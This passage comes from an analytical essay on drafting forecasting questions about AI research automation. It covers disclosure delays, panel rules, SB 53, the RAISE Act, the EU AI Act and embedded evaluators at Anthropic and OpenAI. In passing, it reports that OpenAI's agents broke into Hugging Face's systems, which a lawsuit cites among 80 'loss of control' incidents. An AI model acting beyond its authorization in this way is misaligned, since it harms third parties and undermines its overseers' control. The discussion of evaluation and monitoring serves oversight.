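If the question requires public evidence, a forecaster who expects the capability in January 2028 should therefore give an average date of about September 2029. Even a forecaster who is certain that the capability will exist by January 2028 should put only a 48% chance on public evidence appearing by the end of that year.

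Changes in disclosure can easily be mistaken for changes in the pace of AI progress. If a new law raised the quarterly chance of disclosure from 15% to 30%, the average wait would fall from about 20 months to 10. Forecasts would move 10 months earlier, and someone who saw only the new dates might conclude that AI was progressing faster than expected. If companies became more secretive and the chance fell to 5%, the average wait would be five years.

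The real chance probably rises as a company prepares to launch a product, and stays low for systems the company never means to sell. Anthropic finished training one of its internal models in July 2026, and METR reported on it about four months later. But The Indian Express notes that METR also identified an Anthropic model from 2022 that remains unreleased.

### Drafting remedies and their costs

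The newsletter Astral Codex Ten complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". Better-written questions can prevent some of these problems, but every fix has a drawback.

A question's author can split a composite into separate questions to show which part people are waiting for. To get the probability of the whole set, forecasters would also have to answer conditional questions, such as how likely an AI is to pass the Turing test if a robot has already built the car. Astral Codex Ten explains that prediction markets have been slow to offer conditional questions, partly because they have to refund traders if the condition isn't met. AI forecasters will answer these questions, and on ordinary questions they now match the best people. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year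 earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse.

Another remedy is to list five triggers and resolve Yes when any two occur. Suppose each has a 5% chance of a false alarm before the deadline, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%, but the chance of at least two is only 2.3%. The rule also still works if one trigger becomes impossible to check, as the Loebner medal did. The drawback is that any of ten different pairs could produce a Yes, and an announcement plus a panel vote would mean something very different from automated research plus AI management. The false alarms also may not be independent, since one impressive launch could produce a premature announcement and sway a panel.

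Backdating keeps the delay in confirming an event from affecting the resolution date. Barnett's question resolves to the date of the first public report, and a stricter rule could use the date when company records first show the ability. A question about automated research at Dunmore would then resolve to January 2028 instead of October. But a question with an end-of-2028 deadline couldn't resolve No on January 1, 2029, because evidence of a secret success might still emerge. With a 15% chance of disclosure each quarter, even a two-year wait would miss 27% of the successes that came just before the deadline. Traders would have to wait for their money, and company staff who already knew the answer could profit at their expense.

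A named independent panel can assess evidence that the question's author didn't foresee. If each member judges correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three will be right about 90% of the time and a majority of seven about 97%. Members who all read the same redacted report will tend to make the same mistakes, so enlarging the panel may help much less than these figures suggest. The question's author also has to pay the members, find substitutes for those who leave, and exclude anyone with a financial interest in the result.

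Numerical thresholds need a rule for uncertainty. A question about whether Anthropic's pace has doubled could resolve Yes when METR's whole interval lies above 2 and No when it all lies below 2. This avoids a verdict based on noise, but a central estimate just above 2 would not be enough for a Yes. If the lower end of the interval stayed 0.4 below the central estimate, as in October 2026, that estimate would have to exceed 2.4. If the measure is very noisy, the question might never resolve. The question's writer would also have to choose the method of analysis in advance, because METR's estimate varied widely with the method.

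If the resolver ignores every finding that depends on redacted evidence, a company can prevent a Yes by redacting enough, but if the resolver accepts them all, forecasters have to trust reasoning that nobody else can check. A reasonable compromise is to accept such a finding if the company couldn't veto it, the evaluator states whether it depends on redacted material, and someone on the panel has read the full version.

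METR met the second condition in its report on Anthropic, and included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. The veto condition would have excluded some earlier work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although Anthropic made no redactions. A forecaster can't tell how many critical reviews a company with that power has stopped.

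### What the law makes companies disclose

Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, warns that laws in California, New York and the European Union may not achieve their aims unless evaluators get deeper access. These laws mainly concern dangerous models, and none requires a company to report that it has built AGI.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model at release and notify the state of critical safety incidents. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries would be the most useful to a forecaster because they cover systems the public hasn't seen, but they can't be obtained through public records requests. Developers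 can redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but must keep the unredacted information for five years, which could help a court or regulator date an event later. The law doesn't require developers to report how much of their research AI does.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. An incident report could reveal a secret system, but only after something has gone wrong.

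An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. These notices are relevant to whether AI has replaced managers, but they would show only that AI plays a part in the decisions, not whether a manager ever overrules it.

Under the EU AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model passes a set amount of training computation. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks. Officials can therefore learn things the public doesn't know. However, the act's introductory text suggests that these rules may not cover a model used only for a company's internal processes, and automated research would probably begin with internal use.

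Lawsuits could reveal more than routine reports do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and California sued the company that November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that this was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A court could order OpenAI to produce internal records, but they would probably contain more about incidents than about how well AI does research.

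### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, which could provide much better evidence than the laws do. They and four other companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to use an independent evaluator. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the one-page accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

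Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. The promised access would let Faculty watch training, question staff and see how Anthropic uses its models. Resolving a question about automated research requires this kind of access. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, evaluators argued against this kind of commercial tie.

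Companies may also control what evaluators publish. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, although Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have changed by October 8. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. The six METR employees who can publish without prior approval are therefore a safer source for a resolver than a new firm that may need Anthropic's approval.

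On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. ITPro lists what each will examine, and the list doesn't include the speed of research or the share of it done by AI. METR, for example, will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. These assessments could reveal that models misbehave during internal use, but they probably couldn't settle a question about recursive self-improvement.

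Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms described in thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that, so a resolver would at least know that some evidence was missing.

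Critics think the access falls well short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to staff, and that none can read OpenAI's Slack messages. Anthropic used Slack messages to help work out how much of its research was done by AI, so an auditor without them would lack a valuable source. OpenAI replied that the field had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

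Evaluators also need time to find out what evidence they are missing. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Reuters reports that they ended up spending six days there over three visits, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. With less time, they could have written a confident report based on incomplete records.

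A question about whether any company has automated its research needs evidence from several companies. One proposal for protecting trade secrets would bar evaluators from working at two companies at the same time, which would make comparison harder. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a better model, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for it.

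### What the evaluators could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for the automation of AI research and discusses how hard each would be to collect. The most direct is a trial that gives the same research tasks to people, AI systems and mixed teams. This resembles the preference test for a Superhuman AI Researcher, but the mixed teams also show whether people still add anything. Chan and colleagues rate the trial as moderately feasible because skilled participants are expensive, and warn that results are hard to compare over time because people's abilities differ.

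Computing's share of research spending is much easier to calculate. A company that spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff has a share of 75%. If it doubles its computing budget, the share rises to 86%, whether the new chips run automated researchers or larger experiments designed by people. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using several metrics together.

A list of the actions that AI systems can take without human approval would also help show whether AI has replaced executives. So would a survey, after each major decision, of how AI contributed to it. The list would be harder to fake than board minutes if an auditor could check it against the software's actual permissions.

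Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report it confidentially to governments, perhaps as industry-wide averages. An average could hide the event a forecaster cares about, such as AI doing most of the research at one company. If AI did 10% of the research at each of three companies and 80% at a fourth, the simple average would be 27.5%.

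Even a good metric doesn't come with a threshold, so the author of a forecasting question has to choose one and defend it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that companies have begun to publish figures on automation without proposing levels at which they would limit automation.

### A worked example

The question "Will OpenAI have an AI system that does AI research better than human experts before January 1, 2030?" could use these rules:

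- An outside evaluator chooses 20 unsolved research problems. For each one, the AI system and a team of four experienced researchers working without AI get the same computing budget and three months.
- Specialists compare the two reports on each problem without knowing who wrote them. The AI system has to win on at least 15 problems.
- A named panel of five, with no financial interest in any AI company, decides by majority whether the comparison was fair. At least two members must have read any evidence that OpenAI redacts.
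- The question resolves Yes if the winning system existed before the deadline, even if the test took place later. The panel accepts evidence until January 1, 2032.
- It resolves No if the evaluator tested the strongest system that OpenAI had at the deadline and the system won on fewer than 15 problems. Without a valid test, it resolves as Ambiguous.

An AI system that was only as good as the researchers would win on 15 or more problems about 2% of the time. But a better system, with a 70% chance of winning on each problem, would reach 15 only 42% of the time. The test would also take 20 years of researchers' time in total. Shorter problems would reduce this, but they would leave out more of the judgement that the question is about.

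OpenAI might refuse to let an evaluator run its strongest system. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that even in METR's unusually deep assessment of Anthropic, its access to unreleased models was limited. A refusal would make the result Ambiguous, which isn't scored, so forecasters would effectively be estimating the probability that the system succeeds if OpenAI agrees to the test. If OpenAI would agree only when it expected to succeed, that probability would be higher than the probability that OpenAI has such a system.

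The author could therefore add a second question: "Will an outside evaluator run this test at OpenAI before January 1, 2032?" Suppose forecasters gave this a 20% chance, and the main question a 70% chance of Yes if the test took place. The chance of a confirmed Yes would be only 14%, mostly because forecasters doubted that OpenAI would allow the test.
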